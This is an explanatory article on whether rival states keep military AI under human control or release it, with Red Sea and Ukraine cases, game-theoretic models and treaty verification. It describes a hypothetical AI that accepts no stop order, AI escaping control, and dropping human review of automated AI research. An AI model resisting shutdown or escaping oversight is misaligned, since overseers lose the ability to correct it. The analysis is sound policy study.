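# Keeping military AI under human control or releasing it for advantage: how rivalry between states bears on the choice

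## What it means for a state to control or release a military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, guide drones, sift intelligence and help plan operations. For each use, a state must decide whether people approve every action or only watch, and whether they can switch the system off. Rivalry affects this decision because human approval takes time, and an opponent that does without it may shoot first. People disagree about how strong this effect is, partly because they use the word "autonomy" for both a gun that fires by itself and an AI that nobody can stop.

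The US Navy had little time to decide how to respond when the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia in Yemen, began firing anti-ship ballistic missiles at vessels in the Red Sea in the winter of 2023–24. These missiles fly at about five times the speed of sound. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, told the TV programme *60 Minutes* that his crew could see one coming a minute or two before it arrived, which left him 9 to 15 seconds to choose a response (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). The day before the interviewers boarded his ship, another destroyer had to use its last-resort gun to stop a cruise missile about a mile away.

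People approved these shots, and their decisions were mostly right. Then, late on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters. One hit its jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed by a plane-length or two. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link between ships and aircraft had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours earlier that evening. It also reports that the system for telling friend from foe had been faulty for weeks, and that the ship's displays labelled the two jets "unknown". For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, nobody gave an order to hold fire. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and faulted the crew for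 trusting the ship's technology too much.

The Gettysburg case is a weak argument for automation, since a machine working from the same unreliable data link and the same wrong label would have had no better grounds for holding fire. The case does show that the value of a person's approval is limited by what that person knows about the target and how much time they have to consider it.

### In, on and out of the loop

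Military writers sort these arrangements by where a person stands relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running. Smith was in the loop. Ukraine's Octopus, a drone that intercepts incoming Russian drones, needs no approval for each interception. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion essay on the Ukrainian front, treats it as a supervised system that fires within fractions of a second under rules people set beforehand.

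The terms are shorthand and have no agreed legal standing, as Outlook India points out. The phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in US defence policy at the time of CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, puts on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems in one class. Its definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator input, whether or not an operator can override it. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because supervision was so limited that the weapons were out of the loop in practice.

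Human control can weaken in the same way when a person is formally in the loop, partly because of the volume of targets. Ukraine's Avengers platform can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and people still validate the targets. That is about one every fifty seconds, around the clock. Many analysts share the work, so the figure does not show that anyone is careless, but The Cipher Brief essay warns of exhausted staff who approve recommendations they can no longer re-evaluate, and adds that observers have already seen this in Gaza. Israel's military maintains that its analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike. Both accounts could be true, because a chain of approvals does not show how long each person spent looking.

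The other cause is time. A commander sometimes has only a few seconds to respond to a jet-propelled drone, and sees information that the software has already sorted. In a test at a Dutch airbase in September 2026, software from the firm Intelic used radar and camera data to identify a mock attack, a reconnaissance drone confirmed it by image recognition, and a person then decided to launch the interceptor. Intelic's founder told reporters that the process could be fully autonomous, according to Military Times' *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems ‘talk’ on Ukraine’s battlefield* (2026).

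Habit makes this problem worse, because it can lead a tired analyst to approve what should be refused or a tired radar operator to dismiss what should be shot down. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a former destroyer captain says that sailors dismiss false radar returns so often that they could one day dismiss a real missile.

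### Three degrees of release

Releasing a weapon means letting it select and attack targets without further human approval. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, operators directed the drone towards the station and software on board then chose the exact target, apparently the propane tanks. The finding rests on recovered wreckage and the judgement of Ukrainian commanders and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Octopus is released to the same degree, though it targets machines. The Department of Defense's 2012 rules allowed supervised weapons to pick their own targets to stop sudden or massed attacks on manned bases and vehicles, but did not allow them to pick people.

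Release of command means letting an AI plan or start operations, or run research on new AI, while people only monitor. Ukraine took a modest step in this direction in October 2026, when its defence ministry announced tools, developed with a NATO centre, that predict drone attacks and help plan artillery operations. The tools support officers' decisions. Ukraine would have released command if the tools' plans went straight to the batteries as orders while staff only monitored them, even if a gunner still approved every round.

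Full release means giving up the ability to correct, restrain or shut down an AI. Any example has to be hypothetical. A government that feared an enemy could seize its command network and switch off its defences might build an AI that accepts a stop order from nobody, not even the government's own ministers. Some writers call this "freeing" or "unslaving" an AI. Those terms also imply that the AI was in some sense captive before, but the military question doesn't depend on that.

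A state can release an AI in one of these respects while keeping control in another. It may be unable to recall an interceptor during its short flight but able to ground the whole fleet the next morning. An AI that no one can retrain or shut down might still request permission before each shot. Public debate seldom distinguishes such cases. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the Pentagon pushing AI into its weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

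The confusion matters because most of the evidence, observed in Ukraine or the Red Sea, concerns the release of weapons, often only partial release, while the gravest fears concern full release. The number of drones an unsupervised interceptor brings down is useful to know, but it helps very little in judging whether a state could safely give up the ability to shut its military AI off.

Those fears are about loss of control, which means that an AI acts against its state's intent and the state cannot promptly stop it. The Gettysburg's missiles went against American intent and nobody called them back, but this was a human failure because a captain had ordered the shots. The Zaporizhzhia drone was not out of control either, if its operators wanted the station hit and were content to let software choose the spot. Release, by contrast, is a decision a state makes. It may make loss of control more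 likely, but a state can also lose control of a system it never meant to release, for instance one whose faults it failed to notice.

### What "controllability" and "steerability" cover

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June mainly to speed up the adoption of AI, requires systems to be "controllable" and "steerable". Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once headed the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum emphasises the right things on this subject.

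The definition of controllability includes the right things, but loosely. It does not set how soon correction must come, so an officer who reviews a bad strike the next day and changes the software has monitored an outcome and taken corrective action. It does not require a person to approve anything, so a state could release a weapon, or even command, and still meet it. It does not cover shutting a system down, and it leaves open who judges that correction is needed and whether the ability to correct must hold up against a system that works around its restrictions. It does rule out full release, in which the state gives up the ability to correct the system.

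Steerability, which means getting a system to pursue the objectives somebody has given it, leaves a different gap. It does not cover whether those objectives were well chosen, how anyone would verify that the system had adopted them, or whether people can change them later. A drone trained to find fuel tanks is steerable, but people cannot control it while it is out of radio contact. An AI whose workings nobody understands, running in a building with a power switch, is controllable but not steerable.

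A state has to monitor a military AI to know when to correct it, and even this half of controllability takes staff and money. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that three of them did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so the results can't be generalized to the whole department.

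### Pressure without an arms race

Many people call the rivalry that bears on these choices an "AI arms race". *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) uses the phrase for a reordering of military power around the world. The defence analyst Paul Scharre thinks the label is false. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) starts from Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more states of roughly comparable strength, with closely interdependent foreign and defence policies, whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other. Military spending ordinarily grows 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 per cent, and sometimes 20 to 25.

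Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably fit the description of the rivals, but the spending does not fit. One estimate put US defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

The argument holds on Wallace's terms, at least for 2020, but those terms can miss rapid growth in a small part of the budget. If that $5 billion had doubled every year for three years, the increase in the third year would have added less than three percentage points to the growth of the whole budget, and the total could still have passed for normal. The figures are also old. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The announcement shows how far priorities have moved, but it doesn't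 provide the growth rate that Wallace's test requires.

A second objection to the phrase is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that most of the investment in it is private and unrelated to weapons. Scharre makes this point. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap, though it still sees a hard contest over chips, factories and talent. The Bennett School (2026), at Cambridge, objects that talk of a race makes it seem that countries other than the United States and China must pick a side.

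Scharre uses the concept of a security dilemma instead of an arms race, drawing his definition from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Steps that one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Making a rival less safe need not be a mistake, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can leave both sides worse off without changing their relative positions. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Fear of French work on gas helped to spur Germany's own, and soldiers on both sides suffered more without either side gaining a significant advantage.

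States competing over military AI are competing for speed. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that decided faster, even if they decided badly. If one side automates its reactions, the other is at a disadvantage while it still requires human approval, and so has a reason to drop that requirement. Scharre compares this to high-frequency trading, where automated orders have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading for everyone at once, but states have no regulator above them that could do the same.

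None of this needs abnormal spending. By the founder's account, the person who launched the interceptor in the Dutch test was already optional. Removing that person would add almost nothing to a defence budget, so anyone looking for an arms race in spending data could miss the change.

Pressure can also affect testing before a system is fielded. Scharre's precedent is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 servicemembers. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case is good evidence that a military will cut corners when it is in a hurry, but it doesn't show how much a foreign rival adds to the hurry.

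## The view that competition will force states to release control

Most people who predict that rivalry will make states give up control of military AI don't want that to happen. They argue that incentives can lead a government to give up control even when it sees the danger and would prefer not to, because it expects to do worse if it holds back while a rival goes ahead. The argument was first made about the speed of battle, and some writers now extend it to the speed of AI research.

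### Fast machines with bad judgement

Robert Work's question about faster machines included the words "even if they're bad", according to *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Work was asking about machines that win despite judging worse than people, so a careful state could not assume that its rivals would wait for machines to judge as well as people before using them.

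Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose an automated battery takes two seconds over each decision and gets 60 per cent of them right, while a human crew takes 15 seconds and gets 90 per cent right. In a 30-second attack, the battery makes 15 decisions and gets nine right. The crew makes two, so it can stop at most two missiles, however good its judgement.

The battery also makes six wrong decisions. When drones are coming in over open sea, each mistake may waste an interceptor. When friendly aircraft are nearby, as on the night the Gettysburg fired at American jets, six mistakes could do more harm than the attack. Speed therefore makes up for bad judgement only where a mistake does little harm compared with a delay. That is often true of missile defence, but much less often of a decision to start an operation against a nuclear-armed neighbour.

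Some writers expect the pressure to spread from single weapons to whole wars. Chinese scholars have used the term battlefield "singularity", and some Americans "hyperwar", for a stage at which combat moves too fast for people to control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how a war might reach this stage. AI speeds up the fighting, and sensors produce more information than officers can absorb, so commanders rely on AI to keep up, which speeds up the fighting again. Eventually people can no longer assess the situation and have to hand over the decisions to AI.

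The nearest real example that Hendrycks and his co-authors give is MonsterMind, a system that, according to a 2014 leak, the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. According to the leak, it might also one day strike back without human involvement. If two states had such systems, a false alarm could grow into an exchange of attacks before anyone stepped in. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms helped to wipe out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. MonsterMind shows that an agency was willing to automate defence, but automatic retaliation was only a possibility raised in the leak.

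CNAS adds that software that only advises commanders could create the same pressure, and that the mere belief that war will move at machine speed could be enough to start it. Officials who hold that belief may hand decisions to machines to prepare, and their rivals then face an actual change rather than a forecast. The pressure to rush is highest just before and during a war. In the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the fighting ended. The example supports the prediction that states at war will gamble on immature technology, but not the view that the gamble succeeds. CNAS did not regard the outcome as settled, since it expected armed forces to want weapons that work.

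Even if the argument from speed is correct, it does not justify releasing military AI from all human control. Waiting for a person to approve each shot takes seconds, but an off switch adds no delay because the system can fire without anyone touching it.

### Research without reviewers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might give up human oversight of automated AI research. Oversight adds days or weeks to research, and once AI systems can do the research themselves, human review limits how fast the work can go.

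Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI needs one hour to design and run an experiment, and a person needs three hours to check it before the next one starts. Each cycle takes four hours. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the cycle still takes three hours and six minutes with the check, but only six minutes without it. A state that dropped review would then complete 31 cycles for each one its careful rival completed, and the gap would widen as the AI got faster. Each result can also improve the system that produces the next one, so a small lead in research may grow until the rival can't catch up. Battlefield speed doesn't build up this way, because seconds saved in one engagement do nothing for the next.

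This scenario is now closer to happening. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it raised serious unresolved safety questions about AI that helps build its successors, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow automated research alone (the text appears in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Anthropic had warned in June that an uncoordinated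 slowdown could let the "least cautious" players catch up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Some advice to governments uses similar reasoning. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI argue that a national project should assess the best techniques for controlling AI and let the results guide what it builds. But they say this must be balanced against "an imperative for speed", because China has announced infrastructure investments of around a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power.

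All this is good evidence that people who build advanced AI feel the pressure, but weaker evidence about states. Some of the speakers also benefit from being believed. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who thinks the pressure is real and dangerous, accuses AI companies of using rivalry between countries to avoid regulation. More than a thousand people also asked a government for the means to slow down, which suggests they did not think competition was irresistible.

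Aguirre (2025) makes the broadest version of the prediction in *Keep the Future Human*, arguing that as AI overtakes people, competitors of every kind will cede control to it "because they cannot afford not to". One of his examples is a military commander whose adversary has AI-enhanced command. The commander's own AI system works many times faster than any staff, in ways nobody understands. Its advice is good "over and over again", until the commander's job is to click "yes, go ahead". Aguirre thinks that by the end of this process, people could no more turn off such systems than they could turn off the internet.

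Dependence on AI supplies the step towards full release that the argument from speed lacks. No minister has to decide to give up the off switch, because once the army forgets how to fight without the system, switching it off in wartime means losing the war. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on the paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the blogger thezvi argues that people who have control in name but can't exercise it have already lost it. That goes a little too far for an army that merely depends on its AI. If the switch works and using it would be ruinous only during a war, the state can still retrain or replace the system in peacetime, which it couldn't do after full release.

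Many others who foresee a race disagree with Aguirre about what the racers would win. He expects the AI to end up with the power, so a state that cedes control makes a mistake even by its own selfish standards. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside instead describe a situation in which each state chooses rationally for itself and the result is bad for all. These problems need different remedies, because explaining a mistake to a state might correct it, but explanation would not help states that already understood their position.

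### A game between two states

A small game, made up for this text with invented numbers, can separate these diagnoses. Two rival states each choose to hold (keep people in control) or to release. Victory is worth V and defeat nothing. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A state that releases alone raises its chance of winning from ½ to ½ + a. Each released AI escapes control with probability p, independently of the other. If either AI escapes, each state loses D, and they lose no more if both escape.

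Suppose first that the rival holds. Holding is then worth V/2, and releasing is worth (½ + a)V − pD. Release is better if

aV > pD.

Now suppose that the rival releases. A state that holds gets (½ − a)V − pD, because the rival's AI may escape whatever this state does. If it releases as well, the chance that at least one of the two AIs escapes is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p², so it gets V/2 − (2p − p²)D. Release is better if

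aV > p(1 − p)D.

The right-hand side is smaller this time because the rival has already created part of the danger. The table shows what one state gets under each pair of choices, with V = 100 and a = 0.2, so the advantage aV is 20 in every row.

| Type of game | D | p | Both hold | It releases, rival holds | It holds, rival releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1000 | 0.01 | 50 | 60 | 20 | 30.1 |
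| Stag hunt | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Holding always best | 1000 | 0.05 | 50 | 20 | −20 | −47.5 |

When disaster means a loss of 1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance, pD is 10 and p(1 − p)D is 9.9. Both are below 20, so each state does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and get 30.1 each instead of the 50 they could have had, and neither is more likely to win than before. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same term for the position of companies and countries that might slow down alone. Trust does not solve the problem, because a state gains by releasing even when it is certain that its rival will keep control.

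With D = 50 and p = 0.5, the thresholds are 25 and 12.5, one on each side of 20. A state now does better to match its rival, holding if the rival holds and releasing if it releases. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and who each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Some writers think the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt. Trust matters in this case, because on these payoffs a state should hold only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to hold.

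The game is a stag hunt only in a narrow range of cases, however. The two thresholds differ by p²D, which is 0.1 points when p is 1 per cent and D = 1000. Trust matters only when release is so dangerous that the rival's release has already done much of the harm. Even that assumes a second escape does no further harm. If two escapes do twice as much harm as one, both thresholds equal pD and the game is never a stag hunt.

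In the last row the risk of escape is 5 per cent, which puts the thresholds at 50 and 47.5. A state should hold even against a rival that has released, because losing ground in the war (−20) is better than doubling the danger (−47.5). Aguirre has this case in mind when he writes of a "suicide race". He thinks Washington and Moscow recognised one near the end of the Cold War, when they came to believe that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered nuclear attack a disaster for the attacker. He credits this belief for the arms reductions that followed.

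The top and bottom rows differ only in the risk p, which no government knows. With these values, the best choice switches from releasing to holding at a risk of about 2 per cent. A state that puts the risk at 1 per cent when it is really 5 per cent will think it is in a prisoner's dilemma, release, and expect at least 30.1. If its rival makes the same mistake, each gets −47.5. If the rival judges the risk correctly and holds, the rival still gets −20 because of the first state's error.

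Testing may not reveal that a system could escape control. A system with a 5 per cent chance of escaping in each trial would pass 20 independent trials about 36 per cent of the time, and wartime conditions are hard to reproduce even for one trial. A state in a hurry to release a system also has less time to test it.

Beliefs about the prize matter as much as beliefs about the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that states with superintelligence will wield "complete dominance" over those without it. A reader who accepts this will set V very high. In the bottom row, raising V from 100 to anything above 250 turns a game in which nobody should release into a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the disagreement over whether competition forces release is therefore about the size of V and p, and people who accept the same logic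 can reach opposite answers.

### When knowing more about a rival makes a race more dangerous

The risk of escape is fixed in that game. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which the teams choose the risk themselves. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins the race to build the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

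A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone, under three different assumptions about what the teams know.

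In one condition, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all the teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, each team would have won anyway in one case in n, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

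If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams compensate by cutting safety, and a team's safety rises in proportion to its capability.

If everyone has full information, the leader needs to consider only the runner-up. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability, s its safety level and e the degree of enmity. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at exactly that level. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.1 accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster to stay ahead.

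The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in every case when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. Once each team knows its own strength, whether learning about rivals helps depends on enmity and on µ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. In the top row, where enmity is at its maximum, learning about rivals raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. In the middle row, where enmity is lower and skill counts for little, it lowers the risk from 78 to 67 per cent, since a leader who can see a comfortable gap has no need to cut safety against an imagined competitor. As µ grows, it again becomes safer for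 teams to know only their own strength, because a reckless winner then appears only when every team is weak, whereas public knowledge can produce one whenever two strong teams are close together.

As the bottom row shows, adding competitors usually makes matters worse, except when teams know only their own strength and µ is high. In that case, a weak team is unlikely to win against many others, and only weak teams take risks.

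In the model, an intelligence service that discovers how close a hostile rival is may give its own government a reason to drop safeguards. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might be encouraged to keep what they know to themselves where enmity or capability is high, though they admit that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. But their model covers only knowledge about capability. Knowledge about danger can give a state a reason to keep safeguards, as it would in the two-state game if a state that had believed the risk was 1 per cent learned that it was 5. The result is therefore not an argument for keeping governments ignorant of how their AI might fail.

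### Ten per cent against ninety-nine

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside also ask how much danger a rational state would accept. In their example, military leaders estimate that more autonomous weapons carry a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that doing without them carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Hendrycks and his colleagues write that rational actors may accept the 10 per cent chance of extinction because people often see a war as a struggle for existence.

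The comparison also depends on how bad defeat and extinction would be. Let L be the loss from defeat and E the loss from extinction, with victory counted as zero. Keeping control then has an expected loss of 0.99L. If release brings certain victory unless it brings extinction, its expected loss is 0.1E. Release is the better choice only if E is less than 9.9 times L.

Most people would put extinction far above that. Defeated countries usually survive in some form, and many have prospered later. Extinction would also kill the victors and the neutrals, and prevent any later generations. Anyone who weighs those losses should rationally refuse the bet, but a dictator who expects to hang after a defeat, and who cares about little else, could just as rationally accept it. In the Oxford model's terms, the bet appeals to anyone whose enmity is above about 0.1. Whether a rational state would take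 it therefore depends on what its leaders value.

The argument also depends on the figure of 99 per cent, which is a supposition. The advantage of release was smaller in the two-state game. A state that kept control of its AI while its rival released lost 70 per cent of the time, and could cut that to 50 per cent by releasing too. With that advantage and a 10 per cent risk of extinction, release makes sense only if extinction is less than two and a half times as bad as defeat.

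Leaders have run risks of this size before. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who during the wartime atomic bomb project would accept only about a one-in-a-million chance that a test would ignite the atmosphere. Kennedy's estimate shows that a leader can carry on despite terrible odds once a crisis has begun. But he was estimating the chance of war, not extinction, and nobody had asked him in advance to accept those odds in exchange for a weapon.

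### What the models leave out

Both models treat the advantage of release as known and positive, though only evidence from fighting can show how large it is. The two-state game sets a at 0.2, and the race model assumes that less safety always means more speed. But a could be negative if the AI shot at its own side's aircraft or an enemy learned to fool it, and then no state would have a reason to release it. Haste may also both lower a and raise p, because the tests that reveal a dangerous system often reveal an ineffective one too.

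The game also simplifies the choice states face. A state that can release control of its interceptors while keeping people in charge of command faces a separate game for each use, with its own a, p and D. The case that interceptors create a prisoner's dilemma may be quite good, but it gives no reason to think that full release does too, because p and D are probably much larger there and the gain in speed is hard to find.

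States also don't make decisions as single actors. A general or the head of a laboratory may gain from release while the whole country bears the risk, which would produce more release than the game predicts. A ministry that must answer for accidents could have the opposite effect. Armstrong and colleagues list other refinements they set aside, including different levels of enmity between teams, imprecise information about capability, and uncertainty about how safe a project is. They also leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success, as someone who took "Better dead than Red" literally would.

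Governments can change the payoffs by passing laws, making agreements or threatening to sabotage each other's projects. In its 2026 report on automated research, the American think tank IFP recommends policies that avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. Such a policy would lower the value of a in the game.

Repeating the game also changes the result. In the top row of the first table, a state that breaks a mutual restraint scores 60 points instead of 50 in that round. If its rival then releases control permanently, the first state loses 19.9 points in every later round. Restraint is the better choice as long as each round matters at least about a third as much as the one before it. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, reviews the theory behind such results and thinks it offers little hope of cooperation on AI. Cooperation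 lasts only if the players are patient, expect the game to continue indefinitely and can see what the others do. A race for complete dominance would not meet the second condition, because the winner might never have to compete again.

Dasdan's main evidence that competition overwhelms restraint comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Rivalry drove that growth, but it doesn't show that either army gave up human control, since each could have used more drones while keeping a pilot for every drone. Observers can count drones from their wreckage, but whether a person approved each strike may depend on a software setting that the other side cannot see.

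## Why promises to keep humans in control are hard to believe

If two states would both be better off keeping people in control, they could promise each other to do so. But both know when they sign that one of them may later gain by breaking the promise, and no court or police force above them can make them keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a deal both sides would prefer fails because at least one of them will have reason to break it and cannot bind itself to keep it.

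The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this idea to explain why states fight despite the waste. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to war. He found two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach it.

One reason is bad information. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about both armies but could not correct the Russians, because they would have dismissed any claim of Japanese strength as a boast, and proving it would have revealed Japan's plan of attack.

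The other reason is the commitment problem, which remains even when both sides have full information. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can rely on peace, though, because each knows the other would shoot him in the back if he got the chance.

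In Fearon's cases, the states' situation gives them a reason to break the deal, even though they understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change. Getting to know each other better would therefore not help. The security dilemma, by contrast, usually works through ordinary distrust, in which a state suspects that its rival is greedier or less honest than it seems.

Some rivalries over AI don't have this problem. In the two-state game, a state that does best by keeping its AI under human control, whatever its rival does, needs no promise. Fearon also thinks it far-fetched that two states in a stag hunt would fail to reach the better outcome by talking. The problem is serious when a state does better by releasing its AI even if its rival keeps its word.

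### The hidden switch

A treaty on human control would be harder to verify than a missile treaty, because inspectors can count missiles but may not be able to tell by looking at a weapon whether a human controls it. Around 40 countries have armed drones, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), and the same aircraft could attack on command from an operator or from its own computer, with only the control software differing. Some drones may be able to find, track and rank targets by themselves, and wait only for a "go" signal. ICRAC (2018), a committee of experts that campaigns for limits on military robots, warned that converting such a drone to attack without that signal could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

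Suppose a state lets foreign inspectors read its drones' code, and they find that no drone can fire until an operator confirms the target. That night, the state could upload a version without the confirmation step. Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, concludes that confirming in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself is "virtually impossible", though he thinks investigators could check afterwards whether a person had controlled an attack. Many armed forces would refuse to be inspected at all. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that an inspection that reassures a rival may also reveal weaknesses it could attack.

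A state that cheats on other treaties by building a missile or a uranium enrichment plant needs time to do it, and its rival may notice early enough to respond. Replacing software is far quicker. The inspectors in the example solved an information problem by learning what the drones could do that day, but the commitment problem remained because the state had as much reason to remove the confirmation step after they left as before they came.

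Engineers could build the restriction into a chip, which would slow the change down. But the state might swap the chip for an unrestricted one when war broke out, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves this problem open. A device could also alert inspectors to every software change, but Lamberth and Scharre warn that if a state improved its software on the eve of a conflict, its rivals might mistake the alert for proof of a breach.

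Switching from human control to autonomy leaves some traces. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, regards the lack of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone cannot choose its own targets, and the lack of any way to receive commands as strong evidence that it chose them itself. An air force that meant to fight without operators would also have to change its doctrine and training, and spies might discover those changes.

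Ukrainian specialists used physical clues of this kind to explain the July 2026 attack in Zaporizhzhia. Other Russian drones they had recovered carried a computing module costing several hundred dollars and had no antennas for remote control, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The missing antennas proved little by themselves, because a drone without them might be following a programmed route, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. The code was better evidence because it was unencrypted, so the specialists could read which kinds of object the system had been trained to attack. A state that wanted to hide the removal of human control could encrypt the code and leave the antennas on. Wreckage also becomes available only after an attack, when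 the promise has already been broken.

### A rival about to grow stronger

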